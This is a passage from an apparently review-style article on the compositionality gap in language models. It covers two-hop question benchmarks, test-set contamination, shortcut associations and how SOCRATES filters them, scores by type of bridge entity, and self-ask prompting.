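The choice of search tool can matter as much as the choice of agent. *Erase to Improve* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2025) tested the same agents, with unchanged weights, using a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia and then live Google Search. With Google instead of Wikipedia, one seven-billion-parameter version of the agent Search-R1 rose from 43.0 to 57.7% on Bamboogle, while a version of ZeroSearch of the same size fell from 43.3 to 36.8%. The gap between the two agents grew from 0.3 points to about 21.

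Wang and colleagues also report margins of error, some of them very small. One agent scored 24.0% with the Wikipedia copy, with a margin of 0.4 points, or half a question. This margin presumably describes how much the score varied when the researchers repeated the test on the same 125 questions. With 125 new questions of the same kind, the score could easily differ by seven points. The small margins can show that an agent performs consistently on Bamboogle, but they are weak evidence of how it would do on other two-hop questions.

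Jiang and colleagues use the set to test how well a program selects passages for a model to read. The model correctly answered 17 questions (13.6%) without any passages, 22 (17.6%) with three passages from an ordinary search, and 32 (25.6%) with passages from their own method. The best competing method reached 31, so the set gives good evidence that choosing passages carefully helps, but almost none about which of the two best methods is better.

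### What years on the web do to the questions

Bamboogle's questions were new to the web when they were written, but not after the set became public. Later papers also repeat some of them. Zhao and colleagues, for example, print the Uranus question with the two facts that answer it. A model trained on a copy of the questions and answers could memorize "Titan IIIE" as the answer to the whole question, and its measured gap could shrink without any improvement in composition.

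An agent with live web access could even find a copy of the question set during the test. Wang and colleagues attribute the generally higher scores with Google Search to fresher and more complete information, which is plausible because the comparison was with a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. A page that lists the questions and answers would also raise the scores, and we can't distinguish the two causes from the total scores alone.

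The problem is worst for comparisons across several years. The questions are unlikely to be in the training data of a model from 2022, but they may appear many times in that of a model from 2026. Outsiders usually cannot check this. A higher score for the newer model could therefore reflect better composition, more knowledge or exposure to the test questions.

Compositional Celebrities is also public, but its questions are easier to replace. Researchers can put the names of people who became famous recently into the same templates, whereas a new Bamboogle would require someone to write and filter another 125 questions by hand. In the example questions in their paper, Yang and colleagues replaced the head entity's name with a placeholder to keep the paper from leaking their test questions into future training data.

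## Right answers without composition: shortcuts and how to remove them

A shortcut is an association that leads a model to the right answer without using the bridge entity. It can start from the head entity, the wording of the question, or a clue inside a name.

### Three kinds of shortcut

A model can correctly give the citizenship of Twitter's CEO without knowing who the CEO is if it links "Twitter" directly to "United States of America". Ju, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Multi-Hop Factual Shortcuts in Knowledge Editing of Large Language Models*, found the two terms together 35,435 times in English Wikipedia. For the head of state of Jerry Rivers's country, the expected answer is Donald Trump, but the two names never appear together in Wikipedia, so a model probably has no direct link between them.

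The wording of a question can also suggest an answer, whoever the question is about. Yang and colleagues asked the model Qwen 2 72B who won the Masters golf tournament in the year Mario Cuenca Sandoval was born. It correctly answered Jack Nicklaus, who won in 1975, but gave the year as 1966. It also named Nicklaus when the question mentioned only "the person's birth year". Nicklaus won the Masters more often than any other golfer, so he is a good guess for an unknown year.

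Models can also guess facts from names. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze report in *E-BERT* (2019) that BERT, an early Google language model, correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais but gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. When they removed questions with names that hinted at the answer from a test of single facts, BERT's average score fell from 29.2% to 20.2%. A variant that received a vector for each person or thing instead of the name fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%.

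In a two-hop question, a clue in a name often lets a model skip only the first hop. "University of Washington" suggests the United States, but a model asked for the national anthem of the university's country still has to recall the anthem. Part of a name can also suggest the answer directly, since "Washington" and "The Star-Spangled Banner" probably appear together in many documents.

Models also use shortcuts on other tasks. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, describes models that do arithmetic as if the order of the operations did not matter. This works on problems that follow a fixed template, but accuracy collapses when the premises come in random order.

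### Evidence that models use these associations

It is hard to prove that a model relies on co-occurrence, because facts also make names occur together. Many documents mention both Paris and France because Paris is the capital of France. A model that has learned this fact and a model that only links the two names will both do well on the pair.

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, tried to separate the two explanations. They studied 32 models related to BERT, trained on English Wikipedia and a collection of books, so they could count how often names appeared together. For example, the browser Safari shares 269 sentences with Apple and 256 with Google. They compared how often a model chose a name's most frequent partner and its second most frequent partner in the same sentence. They also included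 sentences that called for a different answer, such as "Safari was sold to ___", to see whether the models ignored the wording.

They estimated that being the most frequent partner of a name raised a candidate's chance of being the smaller BERT model's answer by 18.5 percentage points. Being the most frequent partner of the wording raised it by 12.4 points. These estimates assume that the researchers accounted for everything that affects both the counts and the answers, which nobody can verify. They also concern single facts and much older models, so they show that such shortcuts can matter, but not how much for two-hop questions.

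Ju and colleagues studied chains of two to four facts. In more than two-thirds of 3,000 chains, the head entity and the answer appeared together in Wikipedia. They then identified the neurons that most influenced GPT-J's answers to the joined questions and to the sub-questions. The two sets of neurons overlapped by 3.4% when the head entity and the answer occurred together at most ten times, and by 2.9% when they occurred together more often. This fits the idea that the model answers more directly for frequent pairs, but the difference is small.

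Ju and colleagues' editing experiments are stronger evidence, because editing a single fact leaves a shortcut unchanged. For example, if someone edits the next Olympic host from Japan to France, a shortcut may still lead the model to answer "Asia" when asked for the host's continent. They attributed about 20% of failures after such edits to shortcuts, and the head and answer entities in these cases tended to occur together more often. These failures became less common when the researchers disabled the neurons they associated with the shortcuts.

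### The audit of Compositional Celebrities

Yang and colleagues checked how many questions in Compositional Celebrities allow a head-to-answer shortcut. They searched Dolma, a public training corpus of more than four billion documents, for any that contain both the celebrity's name and the answer. They found at least one for 7,415 of the 8,693 questions (85.3%), which leaves 1,278 without one. The paper gives 1,728, but this is a slip, since the individual categories also add up to 1,278.

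The share varies widely between categories. It is 100% for capitals and for rounded latitudes and longitudes, but only 20.5% for country names in Urdu, presumably because few documents in Dolma contain both a celebrity's name in Latin letters and a country's name in Urdu script. The table combines the 17 categories into five groups.

| Second hop | Questions with a shared document | Questions without one |
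|---|---|---|
| country's name in another language | 65.7% | 802 |
| country's currency | 86.0% | 196 |
| country's codes | 96.8% | 45 |
| country's geography | 100% | 0 |
| person linked to the year | 89.0% | 235 |
| all | 85.3% | 1,278 |

Simply deleting the questions with a shared document would not make a good test, because 63% of the 1,278 that remain ask for a country's name in another language and none ask for a capital.

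A shared document gives a model a chance to learn a shortcut, but it does not prove that the model learned or used one. One document among billions will usually have little effect, and the two names may be pages apart. Coincidental matches are even weaker evidence. If the rounded latitude of a singer's country is 38, a biography that mentions her 38th birthday could count as a shared document. The perfect score for latitudes and longitudes is probably due more to how common small numbers are than to shortcuts.

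The audit may also miss some opportunities, because Yang and colleagues did not search for every alternative name of a person or an answer, and they used only one collection of text. Dolma is also not the training data of GPT-3, the model family that Press and colleagues tested, so the audit is only indirect evidence of what GPT-3 was trained on. It is still reasonable evidence, because pairs that are common in one large collection tend to be common in another. When Ju and colleagues compared counts from Wikipedia and a sample of Dolma for their own chains, the correlation was 0.74.

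The audit therefore disproves the assumption that the celebrities and answers rarely appear together. It does not measure what share of GPT-3's correct answers came from shortcuts, so 85.3% is not an estimate of that share.

### How Yang and colleagues built a test without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues built a new dataset, SOCRATES ("shortcut-free latent reasoning"). They searched Wikidata, a public database, for pairs of facts that are each well known but that people rarely state together. They preferred relations with many possible bridges and answers, so they avoided questions about a person's blood type, because a model could easily guess among so few types. They also avoided chains whose ends have an obvious direct connection, such as from a novel to its main character to the character's creator, who is usually the novel's author.

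Even when a relation is suitable in general, some questions that use it have a direct connection between the person and the answer. In the Scarlett Johansson question, for example, the United States is both her country of birth and the host of the 1984 Summer Olympics. Yang and colleagues dropped every question in which the host country was also the person's country of birth or citizenship. They also dropped questions about prizes if the winner and the person in the question shared a country.

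To remove clues inside names, they asked two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, to guess a university's or person's country from the name alone. If either guess was right, they discarded the question. This check removed the University of Washington but kept the International Graduate School of English, which is in South Korea, and Natalie Portman, who was born in Israel. The check is less reliable for a stronger model, which may recognize a clue that both of these models missed.

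These steps left about 100,000 questions. Yang and colleagues then searched six collections of training text, about 4.8 billion different documents, for each head entity and its answer, this time including all the alternative names in Wikidata. They removed a question if any name for the head entity appeared in the same document as any name for the answer, which left about 32,000. Questions with a year as the bridge far outnumbered the rest, so they kept only a sample of those. They also removed faulty questions and facts that none of the open models knew. The final set has 7,232 questions.

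The document filter is strict, because models are trained on long documents in pieces and the two names may never appear in the same piece. But it covers only the six collections, so Yang and colleagues also used Google Search, which they describe as covering about 400 billion documents, to check the questions with a country as the bridge. They removed every question whose head entity and answer appeared together on any page. This left enough questions to calculate a score for only five models. Their latent composability fell by an average of 3% of its original value, which would take a score of 80% to about 78%. Shared documents that the first filter missed are therefore unlikely to explain the high scores on these questions.

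### Catching guesses

The document filter cannot catch shortcuts based on the question's wording, because Jack Nicklaus is a good guess whether or not any document mentions him together with the person in the question. A tester can catch these shortcuts by removing part of the question and checking whether the model still gives the same answer.

Biran and colleagues introduced this check, which uses two shortened prompts. For the question about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the first prompt, "The spouse of the performer is", leaves out the song. If a model still says "Yoko Ono", it may just be naming a famous spouse. The second prompt, "The spouse of Imagine is", leaves out the performer. A model that answers "Yoko Ono" here may be linking the song directly to her. Between 10 and 14% of their 82,020 questions failed the check, depending on the model.

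Yang and colleagues also use two shortened prompts that leave out the head entity. For a question about the Nobel Prize in someone's year of birth, one includes only "the person's year of birth" and the other only "the year". These prompts can show that the model's answer doesn't depend on the person. They can't show that the model has linked the person directly to the answer, so SOCRATES relies on the document filter for that.

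The table shows how this works for four of their examples, again with Qwen 2 72B. All four are questions about who won a Nobel Prize in the year a person was born or a university was founded, and the model answered both sub-questions of each one correctly.

| Head entity and prize | Bridge | Correct answer | Model's answer | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan Cayabyab, chemistry | 1954 | Linus Pauling | Linus Pauling | success |
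| Turid Balke, physics | 1921 | Albert Einstein | Albert Einstein | excluded: the model also said Einstein when the prompt mentioned only "the year" |
| Lagos State University, medicine | 1983 | Barbara McClintock | Barbara McClintock | excluded: the model wrote "1983" first |
| Nyenrode Business University, literature | 1946 | Hermann Hesse | Albert Camus | failure |

In the first example, the model named other chemists when the prompt left out Cayabyab, so its answer clearly depended on him.

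Researchers still use shortened prompts. In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) followed the method of Biran and colleagues to build a set of 82,020 questions in five languages. They kept a question only if the model answered both sub-questions correctly in the language of the test and failed both shortened prompts in all five languages. In English, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 3,538 of its 10,059 remaining two-hop questions (35%), and Qwen 2.5 72B correctly answered 1,700 of its 4,101 (41%).

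These percentages are far higher than most models' scores on SOCRATES. Part of the difference may come from head-to-answer shortcuts that the shortened prompts missed, since Kim and colleagues did not search for shared documents. For example, a direct link between "Imagine" and Yoko Ono may affect a model's answer only when the question also contains the words "spouse" and "performer". But the two sets use different relations, which can change the results just as much.

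### Results for models of 2024

Yang and colleagues tested 41 models from nine families, the newest from 2024. They measured latent composability, which is how often a model answers correctly when it knows both facts and has to answer directly. The two best models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, at 8.4%, and GPT-4o, at 7.6%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro successfully composed the facts for 31 more questions than Gemini 1.5 Flash on the set where the two could be compared, a difference of 2.4 percentage points.

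The models could combine the facts when they wrote out their reasoning first, and GPT-4o did so for 92.8% of the questions. The low scores therefore come from direct answering, not from badly worded questions or missing facts.

To measure the effect of shortcuts, Yang and colleagues built a second set with nearly the same mix of relations as SOCRATES but without the filters. They also counted as successes guessable answers and answers that came after the bridge entity. Every model scored higher on this set than on SOCRATES, about three times higher on average.

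Shortcuts may not account for the whole difference. The document filter tends to remove famous people, because they appear in many documents alongside many other names. The unfiltered set probably contains more famous people, and models may also be better at composing facts about them. Yang and colleagues changed both the questions and the scoring rules, so the average does not show how much each change contributed. Still, a test without these precautions can give a score several times too high.

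The best evidence that a model composed an answer without a head-to-answer shortcut comes from OLMo 7B, a small model whose developers published all of its training text in order, along with 557 snapshots from different points in training. This let Yang and colleagues look for questions whose head entity and answer never appeared together in any piece of text the model had read. For 110 such questions, OLMo learned both facts and was unlikely to be guessing. It answered 13 of them correctly at some point in training, and in 12 of those cases it did so only after learning both facts, the order one would expect from composition. Thirteen cases are too few to estimate a rate reliably, but they suggest that ordinary training can teach a model some composition.

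### Countries and years

The overall scores on SOCRATES hide a very large difference between types of bridge entity.

| Bridge entity | Questions in SOCRATES | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | 166 | 82.6% | 84.5% |
| year | 6,975 | 6.7% | 5.7% |
| city or university | 91 | too few to report | too few to report |
| all | 7,232 | 8.4% | 7.6% |

About 96% of the questions have a year as the bridge and 2% have a country, so the overall score is nearly the same as the score for years. With equal numbers of both, GPT-4o would have scored about 45%. Countries are the bridge in 75% of Compositional Celebrities questions, and with that mix GPT-4o would have scored about 65%. This is a rough estimate, because the two sets ask for different facts about each country.

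This imbalance is a side effect of the document filter. A person or university often appears in the same document as facts about their country, so the filter removed most questions with a country as the bridge. Questions about years still dominated the set after Yang and colleagues removed some of them. The remaining questions are less open to shortcuts, but the overall score mostly reflects performance on questions about years.

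The result for countries rests on few questions. Even if all 166 counted for GPT-4o, its 95% margin of error would be about 5.5 percentage points, so its 1.9-point lead over Claude means little. The questions are also narrow: 138 have a university as the head entity, and 123 ask for a national anthem. The result mainly shows that the best models of 2024 could often go from an obscure university to its country's anthem, and it is weaker evidence about countries in general.

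The questions about countries and years therefore differ in more than the bridge. Nearly all the questions about years start from a person, and most ask for the winner of a prize or tournament. If anthems are easier to retrieve than Nobel laureates, or universities are easier to process than people, that would add to the difference in results. A fairer comparison would start from the same universities and ask for equally familiar facts about their countries and founding years.

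The score for years is so low that it may not show much composition. Suppose a model knows only the decade in which a person was born. If it picks one of that decade's ten literature laureates at random, it will be right about 10% of the time, more often than either Claude or GPT-4o was on questions with a year as the bridge. Neither the document filter nor the shortened prompts would catch this guessing, because the answer does depend on the person and no document has to mention the person and the laureate together. Some of the successes may still be real composition, but the percentage alone is not enough to show it.

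### Why years are harder

With written reasoning, the difference between countries and years was far smaller, so missing knowledge does not explain the low scores for years.

Yang and colleagues note that their results agree with a theorem by Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*. The theorem concerns a model with a single attention layer and a prompt that contains two lists. One list gives the mother of each person, for example, and the other gives the profession of each mother. The prompt then asks for the profession of John's mother. If each list has n entries, the layer cannot answer every such question correctly when

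n log₂ n > H(d + 1)p

Here H is the number of attention heads, the units that work in parallel within the layer. Each head produces d numbers, and the layer calculates with p bits per number.

The proof involves three people. Faye has the list of professions, Grace has the list of mothers, and Xavier has John's name and must find the answer. Faye and Grace can each send Xavier a message, but they cannot talk to each other. Grace can tell him that John's mother is Helen. Faye doesn't know that the question is about Helen, so she has to send her entire list.

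If there are n possible professions, Faye could have any of nⁿ lists, and she needs n log₂ n bits to identify hers. If she sends fewer, at least two lists must produce the same message. Those lists give different professions for at least one mother, so Xavier cannot always answer correctly when the question is about her.

An attention layer has the same limitation. Each head computes a weighted average over the tokens in the prompt. Faye's part of the prompt contributes d numbers to the numerator of that average and one to the denominator. At p bits per number, that is (d + 1)p bits per head, so H heads can pass on at most H(d + 1)p bits about her list.

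A layer with 12 heads that each produce 64 numbers of 16 bits can pass on 12 × 65 × 16 = 12,480 bits, enough for a list of about 1,200 entries. A list of 2,000 entries would need about 21,900 bits, so by the theorem the layer will answer at least 14% of questions incorrectly, averaged over all possible lists. This guaranteed minimum error rate rises with the length of the list but never exceeds one-third.

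The theorem doesn't explain the difference between countries and years well. The relevant quantity in the formula is the number of entries in the second hop, which is similar for both types. The Nobel Prizes began in 1901, so there are fewer than 130 years to choose from, and the world has close to 200 countries. The first hop hardly matters, because Grace's message to Xavier can be any length. Peng and colleagues point out that their argument would apply equally to a one-hop question, such as where Einstein was born, at the end of a long list.

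The theorem also concerns facts given in the prompt, whereas SOCRATES tests facts stored in the model's weights. Large models compose facts in the prompt well, at least from short lists. Peng and colleagues state that their result breaks down with more than one layer. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (2024) extends this kind of proof to models with L layers, but its task, L-sequential function composition, is defined in terms of the number of layers, so the result does not show that two hops are too many for a model with 80 layers.

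Another explanation, which Yang and colleagues call speculative, is that facts about countries may appear in combination more often in the training data. A biography might mention the capital or currency of someone's native country, but few would mention who won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in the year a singer was born. If so, a model would get much more training in using a country as an intermediate step, even if the exact combination in the test never appeared in its training data.

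Experiments with invented facts make this plausible. Karmim and colleagues found that small models could compose facts only about individuals who had appeared in combined facts during training, and Zhang and colleagues found that the second hop, not the first, needed this exposure. Neither study compared countries with years. To test the explanation directly, researchers would have to count how often each second hop appears in a longer chain in the training text, or change those counts and retrain the model.

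## The gap on other kinds of composition

On SOCRATES, GPT-4o combined the facts far more often when the bridge was a country than when it was a year. If results vary this much among questions about facts, a gap measured on celebrity questions may not apply to translation or arithmetic at all. Apoorv Khandelwal and Ellie Pavlick of Brown University tried a wider range of tasks in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*

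### Eighteen two-step tasks

They built 18 tasks that each apply one function to an input and another to the result. Two-hop questions have the same form, but only half of the tasks use facts about the world.

| Type | Tasks | Steps in one of the tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| facts | 9 | park to country to capital | Mount Rainier National Park → United States → Washington, D.C. |
| opposites and translations | 3 | word to opposite to French | excessive → insufficient → insuffisant |
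| arithmetic | 4 | add 100, then double | 922 → 1,022 → 2,044 |
| letters | 1 | drop the last letter, then reverse | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| colors | 1 | rotate the hue by 120°, then name the color | color code → new code → dimgray |

Each question follows ten solved examples, none of which shares an input, intermediate result or answer with it. The model has to answer directly, and only an exact match counts as correct.

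For Llama 3 3B, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. A gap of 100% means the model never successfully combined two steps that it could do separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found no relationship between how many of the parts a model knew on a task and how many answers it composed. If the gap were the same on every task, the two would rise together. The correlation between the two shares (r², on a scale from 0 to 1) was 0.00 for Llama 3 3B and at most 0.05 for four other models. With only 18 tasks, the true value for Llama 3 3B could be as high as about 0.2, but even then knowledge of the parts would be a poor predictor of composition.

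On six of the tasks, Llama 3 3B produced fewer than ten usable cases in which it got both steps and the whole question right. One of these tasks goes from a song to its artist's birth year. The similar tasks for books and films, which also end with a person's birth year, produced at least ten cases each. The count doesn't show whether the model failed to combine the facts about songs or knew too few of them.

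Some tasks can be answered correctly without the intended steps, which makes the gap look smaller than it is. Mount Rainier is in Washington state, so a model asked for the capital of the park's country could answer "Washington" from that association alone, without identifying the country as the United States. Toyota's headquarters are in a city also called Toyota, so a model that stops at the company's name after the first hop still gives the right answer. In the study's own color example, the color is called dimgray both before and after the rotation.

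Opposites can have the reverse effect. The expected opposite of "bogus" is "authentic", but "genuine" is also reasonable. A model that translated "genuine" into Spanish would fail the exact match.

Arithmetic raises a different problem, because no single intermediate result is necessary. A model can reach 2,044 by doubling 922 and then adding 200. The researchers also check the steps of this route, but they acknowledge that they may not have considered every method a model could use. Two-hop facts allow less freedom, since a model that composes has to identify the country before it can look up the capital.

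### Model size and the gap

To compare more models, Khandelwal and Pavlick used four of the tasks, with 100 examples each: opposites in Spanish, adding 100 and doubling, the capital of a park's country, and the birth year of a book's author.

| Models compared | Gap for the first | Gap for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 with 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2 with 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
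| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Given the results for Llama 3 and OLMo 2, the claim that the gap does not shrink with size does not hold for language models in general. It may still be correct for GPT-3 and the questions Press and colleagues used, since the newer study changed the models, tasks and prompts all at once.

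The improvement is slow. Llama 3's gap fell by an average of about four percentage points each time the number of parameters doubled, with most of the drop at the smaller sizes. The gap did not improve between 70 billion and 405 billion parameters, but the 405-billion-parameter model had also been trained to follow instructions, so size may not be the only difference. When the researchers added a written instruction to the prompts, the gap fell more steeply with size, but they left the 405-billion-parameter model out of that test. The improvement may therefore level off, or the largest model may just have had trouble with prompts that did not explain the task.

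Because each model's figure covers only the pairs it knows, a fixed set of questions might show a bigger improvement.

Size also can't make up for everything missing from the training text. Karmim and colleagues tested models of several sizes, and all of them stayed at chance on two-hop questions about invented people who had never appeared in a combined fact during pretraining. Llama 3's improvement could therefore depend on both its size and how often its training text combines facts about parks or authors.

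The two reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so their gaps measure composition with written help. Some of their improvement may also come from using this space to work out what the ten examples had in common, rather than from combining steps. The ten-point difference between the DeepSeek models is uncertain too, because it would fall within the usual margin of error if fewer than about 175 known pairs counted for each model. The 31-point difference between GPT-4o and o4-mini is too large to dismiss this way, but Khandelwal and Pavlick decline to guess at its exact causes because o4-mini is proprietary and both OpenAI models can use external tools.

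### What the short prompts change

Press and colleagues asked full questions that specify which facts to combine. In that style, the song question would be "In what year was the performer of 'Heartbreak Hotel' born?" Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts instead give ten other songs paired with years, then only the title "Heartbreak Hotel". They chose this format because it suits their tools for examining a model's internal processing, and because naming the two relations might lead a model to take the steps one at a time.

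A model that mistakes the years for release dates will fail without attempting the intended task, so the short prompts work best for comparing models. Comparing Llama 3 405B's gap of 39% with a figure for GPT-3 would not show how much models have improved since 2022.

### One fact in the prompt and one in memory

Most tests of composition supply all the facts or none of them. In practice a model often has only some of them, for example when a search finds one relevant document and misses another. *FondueQA* (Frey, 2026) tests this situation with questions for which each necessary fact appears in exactly one document, so the tester can remove a document and see whether the model fills in the missing fact from memory.

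Suppose a tester asks a model for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" and supplies two documents, one on John Lennon's recording of the song and one on his marriage to Yoko Ono. If the tester removes the second document, the model should still answer correctly if it has memorized whom Lennon married.

Frey found that models sometimes recalled a fact when asked about it alone but failed to use it when the text they were given left it out. This happened especially when the text contained other plausible answers. In the Lennon example, a passage about Paul McCartney and his wife Linda might lead the model to answer "Linda McCartney". Such competing names lowered the share of exact matches by up to 15 percentage points.

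Competing names may reduce accuracy more when part of the answer has to come from memory. Detkov and colleagues found that large models followed two-hop chains perfectly among 16 decoys when the prompt contained both facts. The two studies used different questions, though, so this comparison is only suggestive.

It also mattered which document was missing. Frey found that a document about the bridge could help more than the one containing the answer. This makes sense if the model has already learned the second fact. Given a document saying that Lennon performed "Imagine", it may be able to supply his wife's name, but a page about his marriage doesn't help a model that has not connected him to the song. Models were also better at filling in facts about popular entities, so a test with famous people would make them look more capable than one with obscure people.

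### Questions that are not chains

All the tasks so far are chains, in which one step depends on the result of another. Other questions combine facts differently. HotpotQA includes comparisons as well as chains, and the question set MuSiQue arranges its sub-questions in a graph that can branch, as *XHotpotQA* (2026) describes.

A model can do well on comparisons and still fail at chains. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained small models from scratch on invented facts, some of which never appeared in the training data as part of a combined fact. Even after very long training, the models could not chain these facts, but they could compare them, such as by deciding which of two people was older.

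The researchers trace this to where the model looks up each fact. It can look up both ages in the same layers when comparing them, but a chain requires it to look up the second fact in a later layer, and nothing in training pushed it to store the fact there as well. They cite the contrast as a reason to study such models carefully before making general claims about what they cannot do.

The order of the steps matters in other systems too. *Beyond Chains* (2025) describes a language model that answers questions using a database. In its worked examples, searching step by step solved a chain but failed on a question that required two conditions to hold at once. Searching for both facts in parallel solved that question but failed on the chain. These are only two examples, but they fit the same explanation.

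Models that compose chains perfectly can still often fail when the links branch, even with all the facts in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave models a random network of 50 to 60 labeled points, listed the links between them, and asked for a point exactly two links from a starting point. Each point has about three neighbors, so the model has to follow several paths and rule out any point it could also reach in one link. The three large models that composed 100% of the two-hop chains in their prompts named a correct point only 9 to 40% of the time. Choosing a point at random would be correct about 14% of the time. When asked for every point at that distance, no model got more than 12% of the lists right.

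Even questions that use the same number of facts can differ greatly in difficulty. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B questions about four historical events whose dates it reliably knew. It failed 5 of 13 questions that asked which event came after another, but 13 of 14 that asked it to put all four in order. Guessing explains part of this difference, because a random choice among four events is right at least a quarter of the time, while a random order is right only one time in 24. Ordering also requires the model to use all four dates correctly.

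A question can also end with a step other than a look-up. *MoreHopQA* (Schnitzler, Ho and colleagues, 2024) adds arithmetic, common sense or operations on letters to two-hop questions with supporting documents. For example, a question about when Louis XIV's father was born becomes a question about the date three weeks after his birth. The answer, October 18, 1601, is not in the documents, so a model cannot copy it. Models did well on the original questions but worse on the extended ones, and GPT-4 answered a question and all its sub-questions correctly in only 38.7% of cases.

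List questions require several facts at once. *ListQA* (Vaideeswaran, 2026) asks for sets of three to ten items, such as the college sports teams that went undefeated between 2000 and 2024. Without extended reasoning, the best of 34 models scored below 37% on a measure that penalizes both missing and wrong items. Scores rose sharply when the models could read the relevant Wikipedia page, which suggests that the main difficulty was recalling the items rather than arranging them. These scores don't measure a compositionality gap, because they include questions for which the model lacked some of the facts.

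Models also handle some logical combinations better than others. *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition* (2026) cites tests by Junias and Pacheco in which models had to judge answer options that combined several statements. The models did best with "and", worse with "or", and very badly with "not". Two-hop questions contain none of these words, so they can't be used to detect the problem with negation.

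Handling new rules is even further from what a two-hop question tests. In "the capital of the country where she was born", the relations and the grammar that joins them are familiar, and at most the combination is new. In *Language model harnesses are compositional generalizers*, Zhang and Khattab (2026) consider a broader ability, solving unseen problems by composing familiar ones. They argue that leading models are still poor at this, and that developers therefore have to train them on ever more kinds of task. A model could close its gap on two-hop facts and still need separate training for each new domain.

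### Questions with few possible answers

Many comparisons have only two possible answers, which makes composition hard to measure. If a model guesses whenever it fails to combine two facts, about half of its failures will look like successes. A true gap of 40% will then appear as 20%, and a model that never composes will still seem to have a gap of only 50%. With m equally likely answers, the relationship is

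measured gap = true gap × (1 − 1/m)

For questions with hundreds of possible answers, such as names or cities, the correction is small unless a few answers are much more likely than the rest.

On the random networks, Detkov and colleagues also asked whether a given point was exactly a certain number of links away. Accuracy was 93 to 100% for one link and 49 to 56% for three links. If the model guessed whenever it could not work out the answer, even 56% accuracy would mean that it worked out the answer only about 12% of the time.

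The usual check for guessable answers does not work well on yes-or-no questions. If a tester removes one person's name from the question, the model still has a 50% chance of repeating the right answer, so the check would throw out about half of the real successes along with the guesses.

A comparison may also require less knowledge than its sub-questions. A model can decide whether the telephone came before powered flight without knowing that the dates are 1876 and 1903. If it gives 1880 for the telephone, the tester drops the case for lack of knowledge, although the model may compare the two events correctly. When the events are far apart, knowing the right century can be enough. Yu and colleagues included pairs more than 50 years apart as a control, and Qwen3-8B answered all 17 usable ones correctly. Guessing would almost never produce this result, but we cannot tell from it how precisely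 the model used the dates.

Models that decline to guess are at a disadvantage. In a harder comparison test by Wang and colleagues, with three possible answers and the facts in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored only 11.3% when it reasoned in writing, compared with 33.3% for random guessing. This was mainly because 70.7% of its responses were that the question could not be decided. Guessing in those cases would have raised its score to about 35%, even if it were no better at comparing the facts.

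### The case for a narrow test

Two-hop questions avoid many of these difficulties. They chain two facts, the fewest possible, the sub-questions are easy to ask separately, and there are usually enough possible answers to make a lucky guess unlikely. When a model answers both sub-questions correctly but fails the two-hop question, a tester can check the wording, the scoring and the stability of each fact in turn, which is far less to check than when a model gets a list of ten items wrong.

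Larger combinations also leave fewer cases to study. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of knowing each fact, independently of the others. It will know every fact needed for 64% of two-fact questions, 41% of four-fact questions, and only 11% of ten-fact questions. This is one reason Yu and colleagues had just 13 or 14 usable cases for some of their results.

Wang and colleagues defend their own artificial setting in similar terms. They consider it more important to understand a simple case well than to draw conclusions about realistic cases without enough control over the data. But a simple case may not be typical. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of how researchers test language models, recommends that a test measure only the ability in question and that its questions represent the whole task. Two-hop questions meet the first standard much better than the second.

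If a model reliably fails on a single well-controlled pattern, that is enough to disprove the idea that it can always combine facts it knows. Estimating how often the model will succeed at composition in general requires more than one pattern, because a researcher who had picked just one of the 18 tasks could have reported a gap anywhere from 20 to 100% for the same Llama 3 model.

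## When the model may write the intermediate answer

A model that fails a two-hop question when it answers directly often succeeds when it may write the bridge entity first. Press and colleagues built a prompting method called self-ask around this. The prompt starts with a few solved examples in which simpler follow-up questions and their answers come before the final answer, and the model continues in the same format. The table shows an invented transcript.

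| Text | Writer |
|---|---|
| Question: In which country did the Summer Olympics take place in the year Christina Aguilera was born? | tester |
| Are follow up questions needed here: Yes. | model (tester, for smaller models) |
| Follow up: In what year was Christina Aguilera born? | model |
| Intermediate answer: Christina Aguilera was born in 1980. | model or search engine |
| Follow up: Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in 1980? | model |
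| Intermediate answer: The Soviet Union hosted the 1980 Summer Olympics. | model or search engine |
| So the final answer is: the Soviet Union. | model |

To use a search engine, a program pauses the model after each follow-up question, runs the search and inserts the result. It can't run both searches at once, because the second question contains the year that the first search returned. *IterCOMP* (2026) reports that researchers have since extended this approach so that a model can alternate between reasoning, searching and checking its own work.

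### Self-ask and ordinary chain of thought

An ordinary chain of thought for the same question would state the same two facts, so the bridge entity would still appear in the text. With self-ask, the model also writes out each sub-question in full, which can serve as a query for a search engine.

*Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that self-ask scored a few percentage points higher than ordinary chain of thought on three sets of multi-hop questions. Later comparisons have had mixed results. In *Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models with Iterative Retrieval-Generation Synergy* (2023), Shao, Gong and colleagues tested text-davinci-003, a model from the GPT-3 family, on Bamboogle and on 500 questions from each of three other sets. One of these, 2WikiMultiHopQA, has questions that combine facts from two or more Wikipedia articles. The table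 gives the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct.

| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| direct answer, no search | 44.8 | 33.9 | 15.8 | 28.0 |
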